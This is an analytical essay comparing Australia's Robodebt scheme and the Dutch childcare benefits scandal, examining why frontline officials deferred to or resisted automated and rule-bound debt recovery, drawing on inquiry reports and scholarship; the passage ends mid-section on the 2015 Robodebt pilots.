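# Frontline staff deference and dissent in Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

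## The two schemes and the inquiries into them

Robodebt was an Australian government debt-recovery scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which operated the Centrelink welfare service, used annual tax data to estimate welfare recipients' fortnightly earnings, and demanded repayment from those who appeared to have been overpaid. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal (*toeslagenaffaire*) ran from about 2009 to 2019. The benefits department (*Toeslagen*) of the Dutch Tax and Customs Administration reclaimed whole years of childcare benefit from parents who had made small errors, and treated many of them as fraudsters.

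In both countries, frontline staff, the officials who handle individual cases or speak to claimants, helped apply these rules. Some dissented, either by telling a superior, a lawyer, a union or an outside body that the practice was wrong, or by refusing to apply it. Most deferred, meaning they applied the decision of a system, a rule or a superior without testing it. To understand why, we need to know what they were applying and which investigators have since examined their part in it.

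### Robodebt

People on income support in Australia report their earnings every fortnight. Under the Social Security Act 1991, the benefit for a fortnight depends on actual income in that fortnight, so that people get help when they earn little or nothing. The Australian Taxation Office's records are less detailed, because employers report what they paid each worker over a period, which may be the whole financial year.

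DHS had compared the two records for years before Robodebt. Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission into the scheme, described the older practice in the overview of her final report, available in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Each year, DHS picked about 20,000 files, those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest likelihood of overpayment. A DHS compliance officer read each file and contacted the recipient. If the discrepancy remained, the officer required the employer to supply detailed pay information. A discrepancy was a reason to investigate and did not always lead to a debt.

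Robodebt began as a savings measure. Ministers approved it in March 2015, and the budget that May included A$1.7 billion in expected savings over five years from the package that contained it. The plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three past financial years. Compliance officers could not have worked through so many files in the old way. The designers intended recipients to deal with a website instead, and the savings depended on their doing so with as little DHS staff time as possible.

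The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the calculation, known as income averaging. DHS took a recipient's employment income for the year from the tax data and attributed one twenty-sixth of it to each fortnight. It then compared this average with what the recipient had reported for the same fortnight. If the average was higher, DHS invited the recipient to show that they had not under-reported. If the recipient failed to do so, DHS demanded repayment. Where an employer had named a shorter period of work, the system spread the income over that period instead, but Holmes found that the period was often the entire financial year even for people who had worked only part of it.

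An invented example shows what goes wrong. A woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and spends the other 13 fortnights on benefit with no earnings. She reports everything correctly and owes nothing. Her employer has told the tax office only that she earned A$13,000 during the financial year. Averaging turns this into A$500 in every fortnight, including the 13 for which she truthfully reported zero. Suppose that the benefit has a free area of A$100, the sum that a recipient may earn before losing any benefit, and a taper of 50 cents, the benefit lost for each further dollar (both figures are illustrative). The apparent overpayment is then

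(500 − 100) × 0.50 = A$200 a fortnight

200 × 13 fortnights on benefit = A$2,600.

DHS also added a penalty of 10 per cent to debts, which would bring the demand to A$2,860.

The debt appears because averaging moves half of her wages into fortnights in which she earned nothing. She drew no benefit while she worked, so there is no underpayment to offset the error. If the employer had given the true dates of the job, averaging over those 13 fortnights would have produced A$1,000 in each, zero afterwards, and no debt. The method is reliable only for people with even pay and exact dates, and many welfare recipients have neither. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, gave the example of students in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Their academic year does not match the tax year, he wrote, so a student's working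 months and benefit months easily fall into one averaged total.

The woman in the example could have escaped the debt by producing payslips. Under the scheme, recipients had to disprove a debt, whereas previously a compliance officer had to establish it. DHS asked about earnings up to five years old, although its own website had told people, at least when the scheme began, to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed or would not help. DHS left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters so that people would respond online. It wrote to former recipients at the addresses it still held, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of those contacted got in touch. Some people who did respond confirmed their annual income because the figure was correct, without being warned that DHS would then average it. By 27 January 2017, according to DHS figures, 76 per cent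 of the people who had gone through the automated version had debts based on averaging, 99,404 recipients in all.

The scheme changed its name and form several times. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a staff guidance page from DHS's successor, Services Australia, lists four stages after the pilot of early 2015. During the PAYG Manual Intervention Process, named after the "pay as you go" tax that employers withhold from wages, staff still started each case by hand, but they relied on the tax data if the recipient did not respond. The Online Compliance Intervention (OCI) automated the process. DHS released it to a limited group in July 2016 and in September went from a final trial of about 1,000 recipients to 20,000 letters a week. By the new year, newspapers and social media were full of stories about people with demonstrably wrong debts, and DHS paused the OCI in January 2017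 to repair it.

Two renamed versions followed, Employment Income Confirmation and Check and Update Past Income. A document request on the website Right to Know dates the first from February 2017 and the second from September 2018, whereas the National Anti-Corruption Commission puts the restart after April 2017. Averaging continued under the new names. On 19 November 2019 the responsible minister announced that DHS would no longer raise debts based on averaged tax data alone.

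Using averaging in this way was unlawful from the start. Late in 2014, before the scheme existed, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the Act. The March 2015 proposal to ministers left averaging out and stated that no new legislation was necessary. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 and concluded that the OCI met the legal requirements, after senior officials had given his office an untrue explanation of the 2014 advice. From then on, ministers and the departments cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal nevertheless set aside individual debts because averaging could not prove them. DHS corrected those cases but kept using averaging in the others.

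In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, took the view that averaged data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the recipient had earned a steady fortnightly income over exactly the period the employer had declared. The woman in the example does not meet these conditions. Late that year, in the case of a recipient named Amato, the Federal Court made a declaration against the use of averaging. Holmes later called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

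Official figures for the number of people affected vary because they count different things. In *Accountability and justice* (2022), an Australian Senate committee estimated that the program had raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people and pursued about 381,000 of them for repayment. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Supplementary Submission Inquiry into Centrelinks compliance program* gives a figure of 470,000, but this counts debts, and one person could have more than one. The Prime Minister of Australia's July 2023 statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, gives a figure of more than 500,000 victims. The best available figure for people against whom DHS raised an averaged debt is 433,000.

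The government accepted in 2020 that it would lose in court, then refunded A$746 million to some 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. Compensation for the harm has taken longer. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia* (2026), Justice Beach approved a new class action settlement on 23 June 2026, after evidence from the Royal Commission had undone the first one. SBS News reported in *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) that about 125,000 registered claimants will share A$475 million, and that Robodebt's total cost to the government was above A$2.4 billion. In *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, Services Australia said it expected fixed payments to be made between October 2026 and March 2027. People who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

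### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents have been able to claim childcare benefit since 2005. The state pays part of the cost, with a larger share for parents on low incomes, and parents pay the rest, known as their personal contribution. The benefits department pays in advance and calculates the final amount afterwards. Until 2011 its computer systems were so inadequate that it sometimes checked a claim five years after paying it.

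The General Act on Means-Tested Benefits, the 2005 law under which the department worked, had no hardship clause allowing officials to depart from the rules where the outcome would be unreasonably severe. The Council of State, which advises on bills and is also the highest administrative court, had recommended such a clause in 2004, but the cabinet refused. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), a report by a committee of the Dutch House of Representatives, reconstructs the cabinet's reasoning that the department would have to process very large numbers of payments mechanically and that exceptions would disrupt this. Members of parliament drafted an amendment with a hardship clause, but it never came to a vote.

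The all-or-nothing approach began four years later. In 2009 the tax administration suspected fraud at several large childminding agencies, including De Appelbloesem. Some arrangements offered "free" childcare, for which parents paid little or no personal contribution. The benefits department asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could set these parents' benefit at zero. He advised lowering the benefit and assessing each case on its merits, and saw room for a proportionate award, but added that the strict reading was "arguable". The department chose the strict reading and sought confirmation from the courts without putting the decision to politicians. The Council of State upheld the approach. The department then extended it from unpaid contributions to administrative errors, so a missing signature could cost a family a whole year's benefit.

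The legal scholars whom the 2020 inquiry consulted disagreed about how far the law required all-or-nothing recovery. No provision prescribed it, but section 26 of the 2005 Act, on a first reading, required repayment of everything that the department should not have paid. Professor Marseille testified that the department could have reclaimed money in proportion to the error, so that a parent who could not account for a tenth of her contribution would have lost a tenth of her benefit, and that the courts would have accepted this. Professor Zijlstra, who studied the case law for the committee, thought that there was almost no legal room for a milder policy once the Council of State had ruled. He conceded that nobody could know how the judges would have treated such a policy, since the department never tried one. If Marseille was right, critics inside the department could have succeeded by persuading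 it to change its own policy, whereas if Zijlstra was right, success after the rulings would have required a new law or a change of position by the highest court.

In another invented case, a parent receives €9,000 in childcare benefit for one year, spends all of it on childcare, and leaves €500 of her personal contribution unpaid. If only the shortfall were reclaimed, as tax officials proposed to the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment in late 2014, she would owe €500. Under the all-or-nothing approach, her entitlement for the year falls to zero and she owes the full €9,000. Because the benefit rises as income falls, the poorest parents generally faced the largest repayment claims.

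The repayment terms depended on whether the tax administration thought her seriously at fault. A parent in debt could normally ask for a personal repayment plan, with monthly sums based on her financial situation. After two years she had to make no further payments, although the administration could deduct the remaining debt from her benefits and tax rebates for another three. The administration applied the malice or gross negligence label (*opzet/grove schuld*) where it thought the debt probably resulted from intent or grave carelessness. A parent with this label could not get a personal plan and had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments, or €375 a month for the €9,000 debt. If she fell behind, she risked the seizure of her car or the forced sale of her home, and collection generally had no end date. She could also be excluded from debt counselling.

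Parents could receive the label for minor failings. A common reason was reporting the end of childcare late, and according to internal memoranda from 2019, the administration had refused around two-thirds of requests for personal plans on this ground. State secretary Alexandra van Huffelen told parliament in March 2020 that between 25,000 and 35,000 people had received the label from 2012 to 2019, mostly over childcare benefit. Some months later she reported that, in a random check, 94 per cent of the findings were unjustified by the standards of 2020. Her official estimate from March covers only people with the label. Parents could lose a full year's benefit without it, so the number of families harmed by the approach as a whole is larger.

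Enforcement became stricter in 2013. That spring, Dutch media exposed a Bulgarian gang that had collected housing and healthcare benefits through fake addresses, and the state secretary for finance went to the benefits department in person to demand stricter enforcement. In the summer, the tax administration set up the CAF team (*Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators*) to pursue the organisers of fraud. In practice, the benefits department often pursued organisers by acting against parents. It stopped payments to everyone who used a suspect agency before looking at individual families. Senior officials spoke of a group that was "80% wrong/20% correct", a ratio for which the inquiry found no quantitative basis. The department also had a financial incentive to be strict, because it received €25 million for extra checks on condition that it recouped the sum every year by cutting incorrect benefits.

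In August 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in one of these cases, known as CAF 11. Ministers and top officials regarded the case as an isolated failure for almost two more years. On 23 October 2019 the Council of State abandoned its all-or-nothing case law, and in December the cabinet introduced proportionate repayment.

### What the inquiries could see

Of the inquiries, the Australian Royal Commission looked most broadly at the staff who did the work. The government established it in August 2022, and Holmes reported in July 2023 after 303 hours of hearings with 115 witnesses. The government also handed over more than 958,000 documents. According to the web page of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, she was to examine, among other things, the scheme's origins and design, the handling of concerns and complaints, the use of debt collectors, and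 the human and economic effects. Holmes devoted a chapter to DHS employees and how administering the scheme affected them. Her 57 recommendations include "genuine and receptive consultation" with frontline staff on new programs and a process for managers to review and answer their feedback (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, 2023).

Even this record contains less evidence about frontline staff than about managers and lawyers. Holmes noted that she had so little direct evidence of what had happened that she had to reconstruct much of the scheme's history from emails and briefs. Managers and lawyers wrote those documents, which are a poorer guide to what a team leader and a compliance officer said to each other. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's later investigation does not fill the gap, because it examined only a former minister and senior officials, six people in all, whom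 Holmes had referred to it.

The Dutch parliament set up its inquiry in July 2020 and wanted a report before Christmas. The committee questioned ministers, high-ranking officials and other insiders under oath over eleven days in November, and delivered "Unprecedented injustice" on 17 December. To finish in time, it worked to a narrow remit that expressly excluded the role of lower-ranking officials, as well as blacklists and the risk profiles that included nationality. The exclusion of risk profiles also matters for frontline staff, because a self-learning risk model helped to choose the applications that officials then checked by hand. The committee learned about lower-ranking officials only from their superiors or from documents, such as weekly CAF reports in which case workers treated it as improbable that parents were acting in good faith. It complained that ministries supplied information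 slowly and sometimes only in part.

A second Dutch inquiry had more time and a much broader subject. According to the House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service*, the committee planned to trace thirty years of fraud policy and study working methods at the tax administration, the employment benefits agency UWV and a data-sharing body called the Inlichtingenbureau. This committee did cover risk profiling. It held 40 public hearings in September and October 2023 and published its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), in February 2024. The report's main conclusions were that cabinet and parliament fell short, the implementing organisations acted unlawfully and the courts failed to protect people. Its English summary contains no separate finding about frontline staff.

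The Australian record therefore covers employees' deference and dissent more directly than the Dutch one. Australian inquiries examined employees' conduct in its own right, while Dutch inquiries mostly touched on it when asking about ministers. If fewer Dutch objections are on record, fewer officials may have objected, or the 2020 committee may have missed objections because it had no mandate to look for them. The inquiry reports alone cannot settle which. Dutch memos and sworn statements can still be given full weight, but a lack of recorded objections is only very weak evidence that officials did not object.

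Staff who objected were also in different legal positions, which more testimony would not change. An Australian compliance officer who told a manager in 2017 that income averaging could not prove a debt was legally correct, and tribunal decisions of the time supported this. Before October 2019, a Dutch case worker who called the all-or-nothing approach disproportionate was contradicting the Council of State.

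## Four explanations of why officials did not stop the harm

People who have studied the two affairs, or took part in them, explain the officials' conduct in four ways. Some say frontline staff saw the errors but managers overruled them. Others argue law, software and savings targets had left staff with no real decision to make. Critics of both governments believe officials shared the governments' suspicion of claimants and used their discretion harshly. A fourth group blames senior officials and lawyers who misled others or kept ministers uninformed.

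### Managers overruled staff who saw the errors

The Community and Public Sector Union (CPSU), which represents Centrelink employees, has put this case most forcefully. On the day Holmes's report came out, it said that frontline workers had "tried to stop this scheme in its tracks" and had been silenced and even threatened. It also said that staff had known the scheme was unethical and illegal.

Melissa Donnelly, the union's national secretary, had written three days earlier that managers used the public service's code of conduct to silence objectors, who had to choose between their jobs and doing what was right. A Centrelink worker in south-west Sydney had told her, "if only they had listened, we all tried to tell them". By Donnelly's account, hundreds of employees, perhaps thousands, left the agency because of Robodebt. On this view, staff in DHS's own service centres already had the knowledge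 the department needed, because they could see that an averaged figure did not match a payslip.

Employees told the Royal Commission much the same. The Canberra Times reported that Colleen Taylor was one of several public servants who testified that nobody had taken their concerns seriously. The news site Riotact (2023) quoted anonymous submissions from one employee who recalled that staff were "told to shut up and just do our job", and another who resigned over Robodebt and wrote, "I was actively doing harm to my clients". *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) reports that Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the DHS compliance branch, had reservations in 2014, before the scheme began, about putting the proposal forward without testing.

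Neilson (2026), in *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*, reported that compliance officer Jeannie-Marie Blake is suing the Commonwealth over her alleged mistreatment. At a UNSW Centre for Ideas event, a speaker from the Human Rights Law Centre, an Australian legal organisation that represents Blake, argued that listening to people like her from the start could have saved lives and more than a billion dollars.

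Renske Leijten, a Dutch Socialist MP who campaigned for the parents, similarly argued in DutchNews' *Renske Leijten* (2020) that rank-and-file tax officials knew what the anti-fraud dragnet was doing to families, but that their warnings went unheeded. She sat on the 2020 inquiry committee, but her remark goes beyond the inquiry's remit and does not carry its authority.

The union and the lawyers represent people with a stake in the answer, and we cannot tell from "we all tried" how many did. The CPSU also conflates knowing that a particular debt was wrong with knowing that the whole scheme was unlawful, though an employee could know the first without the second. Still, the accounts agree on the main point, that staff raised the problem and managers did not want to hear about it.

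### Law, software and savings targets left little to decide

A theory of how computers change public agencies is older than either scheme. In 1980 the political scientist Michael Lipsky described "street-level bureaucrats", public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over benefits and penalties. Their daily decisions, he argued, effectively become the policy. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, argued that computers were taking this discretion away in large agencies that decide thousands of similar cases. They distinguished three kinds of agency:

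| Kind of agency | What the computer does | Human part in individual cases | Key staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street-level | Records data | Full | Case managers |
| Screen-level | Assesses cases and steers the work | Partial | Production managers |
| System-level | Carries out and controls the whole process | None | System designers |

Dutch student grants went through all three stages. At first, officials knew most of the students and judged each case as they saw fit. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and one head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that he could pay for his own education. By the early 1980s, officials could do little except accept or reject the computer's proposal, and in practice they pressed a button to accept it. This is a nominal human check, or rubber stamp, in which an official formally decides but lacks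 the information, time or authority to change the result. After a new law in 1986, the computer decided alone, and a person assessed the application only if the student objected.

According to Bovens and Zouridis, the discretion that survives in a system-level agency belongs to the system designers, legal staff and IT experts who turn a statute into decision rules, rather than to case workers. For example, the designers of the grants system built in their own reading of the provisions on travel expenses, which the administrative court did not accept. A designer's misreading of the law affects every case that the system handles, not just one case worker's, which is how income averaging spread through Robodebt.

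Paul Henman, in *The computer says 'DEBT'*, applied the theory to Robodebt. He wrote that once the process had begun, each step followed without input from officials. DHS directed staff not to intervene even when they suspected that the system had raised a debt wrongly. When people came to an office or telephoned, staff had to send them back to the website, and they could not use evidence of income that Centrelink already held. Administrative Law Matters' *Artificial Administration in Action* says that automation had "outsourced authority from humans to the algorithm itself".

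Henman relied on press reports and the 2017 inquiries, well before staff testified to the Royal Commission. His evidence also only partly supports the view that the software removed staff discretion. An order not to intervene has a purpose only if staff could otherwise have intervened, so management decided to remove at least some of that discretion.

Dutch scholars use a related idea, the "digital cage". Nouws et al. (2022) take the term from the public administration researchers Rik Peeters and Arjan Widlak, and use it to describe how rigid algorithms and information systems create their own reality. A person whom the system wrongly treats as a fraudster then cannot get the decision corrected. *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, by Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, examines the digital cage in the childcare benefits scandal as a hazard of the whole system.

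The 2024 inquiry, whose advisory group included Widlak, emphasised law and money. In their report to the House of Representatives, its members concluded that wrong choices in the design of laws and systems had laid the basis for much of the suffering. The distinction between deliberate fraud and simple mistakes had disappeared. Politicians had imposed spending cuts and left the agencies to work out how to achieve them. This led to "business cases", in which the money recovered from incorrect payments became a reason to look for more fraud, even where there was none. Directors ran the benefits department on such a business case until 2019.

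Australia's savings target was larger still. In *Robodebt*, Don Moynihan puts it at A$4.77 billion for the whole scheme, to come from recovered debts and lower public service costs. A compliance officer who reopened a file by hand added to those costs and might also reduce the debt, so careful work could reduce the savings in both ways.

On this account, a conscientious official could achieve very little within her own job. But the 2024 committee did not excuse individuals, writing in its foreword that the events resulted from what people chose, did, left undone or looked away from, and that brave individuals had sometimes changed the outcome. The theory also fits the Netherlands less well than Australia, because Dutch officials still checked selected applications by hand, which is closer to a screen-level agency than to a system-level one.

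### Officials shared the suspicion of claimants

The 2020 inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives found several points at which the tax administration had discretion that its officials could use harshly. In 2009 the benefits department rejected a milder option from the State Advocate because it believed the parents it was dealing with were committing fraud. In the CAF 11 affair, the administration consulted the fiscal investigation service and the public prosecutors and concluded that there was no evidence of fraud at the childcare organisation, but the benefits department still pursued the parents as a group. Officials also had to judge how far a parent was at fault before refusing a personal repayment plan, and many refusals involved no second assessor.

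An official advisory committee led by Piet Hein Donner concluded in November 2019 that the group-based approach in CAF 11 involved institutional bias. The finding concerns how the organisation treated parents and does not establish what each official believed. The weekly CAF reports, in which officials expressed disbelief in parents' good faith, give a closer view of individual attitudes.

The Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment shared the tax administration's suspicion. In late 2013 it planned to force poor-quality childminding agencies out of business, partly by stopping the benefits of parents whose records contained errors, so that the agencies would lose income. The project proposal called these parents "parents committing fraud", although it also noted that most agencies' contracts or timesheets contained inaccuracies. A parent could therefore be classed as committing fraud because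 of her agency's paperwork errors.

Several writers link such attitudes to the politics of welfare. According to de Winter (2025), a legal scholar at Utrecht University, the Dutch system rested on the belief that all benefit recipients were potential fraudsters. Fenger and Simonse (2024), in *The implosion of the Dutch surveillance welfare state*, describe a Fraud Act that punished people heavily even for administrative errors. Jacobin's *The Dutch Government's Benefits Scandal Is Rooted in Stigma Against Welfare Recipients* (2021) is the harshest and attributes the affair to a "racist demonization of welfare recipients".

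The best evidence of discrimination concerns the risk model. The Dutch Data Protection Agency established in 2020 that the model's use of applicants' nationality had been improper and discriminatory, at least between March 2016 and October 2018. Using nationality affected whose applications officials examined by hand, but the finding does not show that the officials then judged foreign applicants more harshly.

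Graycar and Masters (2021), in *A failure of artificial intelligence*, called Australia's debt recovery process "malign" and believed that its purpose, directly or collaterally, was to harm and stigmatise welfare recipients. Power to Persuade's *Efficiency isn't enough* highlights ministers' announcements about "rorting", Australian slang for cheating the system. Both criticisms concern the people who designed and promoted Robodebt and contain little about compliance officers. The employees who wrote to the Royal Commission about their distress clearly did not despise their clients, but employees who were suspicious of welfare recipients had less reason to write.

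### The failure lay with senior officials and lawyers

Some observers care most about what ministers and heads of departments knew, because they could change the law or withdraw a scheme and frontline staff could not. Richard Mulgan (2024), in *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt*, assigns major responsibility for the scheme's illegality to the heads of in-house legal services, who did not pass on their own staff's doubts. He assigns major responsibility to senior departmental leaders too, because they never pressed for independent expert clarification and kept describing the scheme as a long-standing, lawful practice. Without advice to the contrary, ministers could keep maintaining that it was legally sound.

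The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people. It found that one had intentionally misled officials at the Department of Social Services in 2015 and that another had misled the Ombudsman in 2017, and it cleared the other four of corrupt conduct. Such deception also helps to explain why more junior staff deferred. A team leader who doubted averaging in mid-2017 could read the Ombudsman's favourable report without knowing that the Ombudsman had been misled.

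Dutch ministers told the 2020 parliamentary inquiry that they had been badly informed. Frans Weekers, state secretary for finance until early 2014, testified that he had not known that officials stopped benefits for whole groups of parents before investigating individuals, or that the smallest administrative error could cost a family a year's benefit. His successor, Eric Wiebes, told parliament in September 2017 that there was no evidence of unnecessary suffering in the CAF 11 affair, an answer he later called idiotic. Nobody had told him about a March 2017 memo in which the benefits department's technical coordinator argued for compensation. Officials then assured the next state secretary, Menno Snel, that they had changed the working method in 2016.

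The committee found one warning recorded in writing. In 2015 senior tax officials noted that they should involve politicians in the "dilemma" of the innocent parents caught up in group action. The item stayed on their action list for a long time and then disappeared, and there is no record of what became of it.

The ministers had an obvious interest in saying they had not known, but the same inquiry shows that they knew something. Lodewijk Asscher, the minister of social affairs, read in an official memorandum in early 2013 that parents had to repay large sums, and asked no further questions. Wiebes learned of the all-or-nothing approach in late 2014 and supported a milder rule, but gave the matter no further thought. Prime minister Mark Rutte conceded that the cabinet's emphasis on toughness might have made officials feel they could cross boundaries, though he did not consider this a justification.

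Accounts of Australian ministers conflict in a similar way. In 2023 Australia's Prime Minister said that ministers in the former Liberal government, his political opponents, had dismissed or ignored concerns from public servants, victims and legal experts for almost five years. Whiteford also points to evidence that the government ignored signs of unlawfulness as early as 2017, and argues that Robodebt differs in important respects from the policy failures scholars had previously described. If Whiteford and the Prime Minister are right, ministers might have continued the scheme even if they had been better informed.

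### What senior officials said in their own defence

According to Henman, Kathryn Campbell, the secretary of DHS, blamed recipients for the problems of early 2017 and refused to meet the staff union. Her minister, Alan Tudge, said that the system was working and would continue. Others told the Royal Commission that Malisa Golightly, the deputy secretary with primary responsibility for the scheme, denied that DHS was averaging people's incomes or said that it did so only as a last resort. Golightly died in late 2021, and it is regrettable, as The Mandarin's *Robodebt's reckoning shows a system capable of countering itself* says, that her side of the story will never come out.

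These statements form a coherent defence: DHS had matched tax data for years, it averaged only when recipients supplied nothing better, and an independent Ombudsman had examined the result. However, DHS's own figures show that averaging was the usual outcome of the OCI rather than a last resort.

The Dutch officials had better arguments. In late 2012 Weekers's staff advised him not to reclaim every year's benefit from the parents at De Appelbloesem, because the consequences would be so severe. After the Council of State upheld full recovery on 19 December, they told him he no longer had another legal option. Two years later tax officials took their proposal for milder recovery to the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment, which did not want to change the rules. The House of Representatives committee replied that the officials had never explicitly pressed their own ministers to force the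 issue.

Peter Veld, who led the tax administration in 2013, testified that he had accepted tougher group checks on condition that people could get wrong decisions corrected. For most parents, getting a correction was practically impossible. The department explained its decisions poorly, and its handling of objections was slow and not independent of the official who had first assessed the case.

An interview in Erasmus Magazine's *The benefits affair is also the consequence of a societal trend* (2021) offers the broader defence that administrative bodies had resisted the hard political line from the outset, "even at the highest level", and that every new fraud story brought another public outcry. Frontline staff in Australia say nearly the same about their managers, and people at each level remember warning those above them.

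### Where the explanations fit together

Those memories can all be accurate if frontline staff told their managers the truth, but somebody between the staff and ministers softened the warnings or filed them away, so ministers heard too little. Anyone who believes the CPSU therefore has a reason to take Mulgan seriously as well.

Harsh discretion and rigid rules can also operate in the same case. Suppose a Dutch parent's childcare contract is missing a signature. An official decides whether to believe her explanation. If he does not, she owes the whole year's benefit under the all-or-nothing approach, and even a sympathetic official could not reduce the sum. An official then decides whether she was seriously at fault, which determines whether she may have a personal repayment plan. A suspicious official can therefore hurt her at either decision.

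Suspicion can also become part of the software. The Dutch risk model was trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications. If officials had classified those examples by the all-or-nothing standard, the model would have learned to flag people who made small mistakes, and officials would then have found such mistakes when they checked those people.

Vague responsibility also makes it easier for people who mean no harm to defer. Power to Persuade describes how responsibility for changing the law was divided in a way that left everyone with plausible deniability, and how technical language made harmful acts look like routine administration. An official in such an organisation can see that something is wrong and still assume that it is someone else's job to decide what to do.

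Holmes evidently saw no need to choose one cause. Besides better feedback from frontline staff, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended giving people affected by automated decisions a clear path to review, ending the use of language that reinforces stigma, and attaching legal advice to new policy proposals. It also recommended that senior executives at Services Australia spend some time in frontline jobs.

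### Where they part

The explanations differ most on whether frontline staff still had a real decision to make. If Henman is right, an Australian officer who noticed a wrong debt had no lawful or practical way to correct it within the process, so it is partly a mistake to ask why she did not. If she could have corrected it but management forbade her to, orders and sanctions explain why she did not. The answer may differ between the manual and automated stages of Robodebt, and between a Dutch case worker assessing evidence and one processing a repayment. Work instructions, workloads and records of how often staff changed a result are better evidence of whether staff had a choice than job titles are.

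The CPSU maintains that staff knew what was wrong and repeatedly said so. But a former employee quoted by Riotact remembered having "barely any information" about the scheme when it began, which suggests that some staff learned of the problems only when distressed people contacted them. Officials in a suspicious organisation might also have interpreted evidence of error as fraud. Emails and complaints from the time are better evidence of what staff knew than memories from after 2019, when the outcome was known.

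Fear, powerlessness, suspicion of claimants or trust in superiors could explain why most staff complied. Staff would process files the same way under any of these motives, but other behaviour should differ. Frightened staff would complain anonymously or resign, and those who thought claimants dishonest would sometimes be stricter than their instructions required. Staff who trusted official assurances would change their minds once the assurances were discredited. Experiments on officials' use of algorithms can test some of these motives separately.

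People also disagree about who is answerable. Mulgan names the leaders of legal divisions and departments, while Bovens and Zouridis asked as early as 2002 who checks the system designers. The 2024 inquiry blamed all three branches of the state, which may be correct but could still leave no particular person answerable. The document recording the benefits department's original choice of the strict reading does not make clear who made it.

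The explanations differ on whether more human review would have helped. Restoring it looks like the obvious remedy if software had replaced human judgement, but it would do little good if reviewers feared their managers. Under the all-or-nothing approach, even a fair-minded reviewer had to apply a rule that the highest court had approved. Reviewers who already thought parents dishonest could have made matters worse, because each extra check gave them another chance to find a missing signature.

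## What human checking remained in Robodebt

Australian officials' discretion depended on the stage of Robodebt and on whether the recipient answered DHS's letter. The most important safeguard, a requirement for exact pay records from employers, ended in July 2015, a year before the automated system started.

### A review before 2015

The acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, Richard Glenn (2017), in *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system*, reconstructed the old procedure. Each year DHS found roughly 300,000 discrepancies between its own records and the tax data, but could not afford to investigate more than the 20,000 or so riskiest. A compliance officer worked through each of these files as follows:

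1. The officer checked the file and, if necessary, contacted the recipient for an explanation.
2. If an overpayment still looked possible, the officer sent a legal notice requiring payslips or other proof of earnings.
3. If the recipient did not supply enough, the officer used DHS's statutory powers to get payroll records from the employer, showing what the person had earned each fortnight.
4. The officer entered the fortnightly figures in a debt calculator called MultiCal.
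5. If the calculator showed an overpayment, the officer raised a debt and decided whether to add the 10 per cent penalty.

The penalty did not apply to people with a reasonable excuse. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Administrative law and Centrelink’s “robodebt” system* (2017), an officer would usually try to speak to the person before deciding whether to apply it.

An officer could also find mistakes in the tax data. A search of the business register might show that a recipient had declared her wages correctly, but under the employer's trading name. A phone call might show that the employer had given the tax office the wrong dates. According to DHS figures for 2007 to 2010, between 17 and 25.5 per cent of discrepancies led to no debt once the department had contacted the person.

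Before Robodebt began, DHS's guidelines allowed officers to use income averaging only "if every possible means of obtaining the actual income information has been attempted". In the same guidelines, DHS warned staff about what became Robodebt's central flaw, that averaging over 12 months would give the wrong result for someone who had worked for part of the year and was entitled to full benefit for the rest.

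### Five differences

Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, defended the scheme as the continuation of an old practice. "The only major change is that it is more automated," he said in Blue Mountains Gazette's *They don't care about average Australians*. Holmes disagreed. In the overview reproduced by Tasmanian Times, she found five significant differences from the earlier reviews:

1. Tax data became the primary evidence of earnings, and DHS could raise a debt on it although neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed it.
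2. Recipients had to disprove the debt, whereas officers had previously gathered the evidence to establish it.
3. DHS averaged incomes as a matter of course whenever it had not received and accepted better information. Before, it had done so in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement that the average matched her real income.
4. DHS expected most cases to run entirely online, with as little work by its own staff as possible.
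5. DHS went back about five years, whereas it had previously reviewed cases annually.

Only the fourth of these changes required a computer. Officers applied the new rules on evidence and averaging by hand for a year.

Reviewing past years also made careful checking more necessary. DHS had already investigated the roughly 20,000 most suspicious files from each of those years, and Holmes thought these had probably yielded most of the recoverable money. The remaining files were more likely to contain discrepancies with an innocent explanation.

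### Officers averaging by hand, 2015–16

DHS first tested the new approach on 2,600 people in 2015. The first phase covered 1,000 people. Staff at one site had an averaged debt ready before the recipient called, while staff at another worked it out during the call. In the second phase, contact-centre staff calculated the debts and passed complicated ones to a processing team. About 70 per cent of the cases ended in a debt, which averaged A$2,546.

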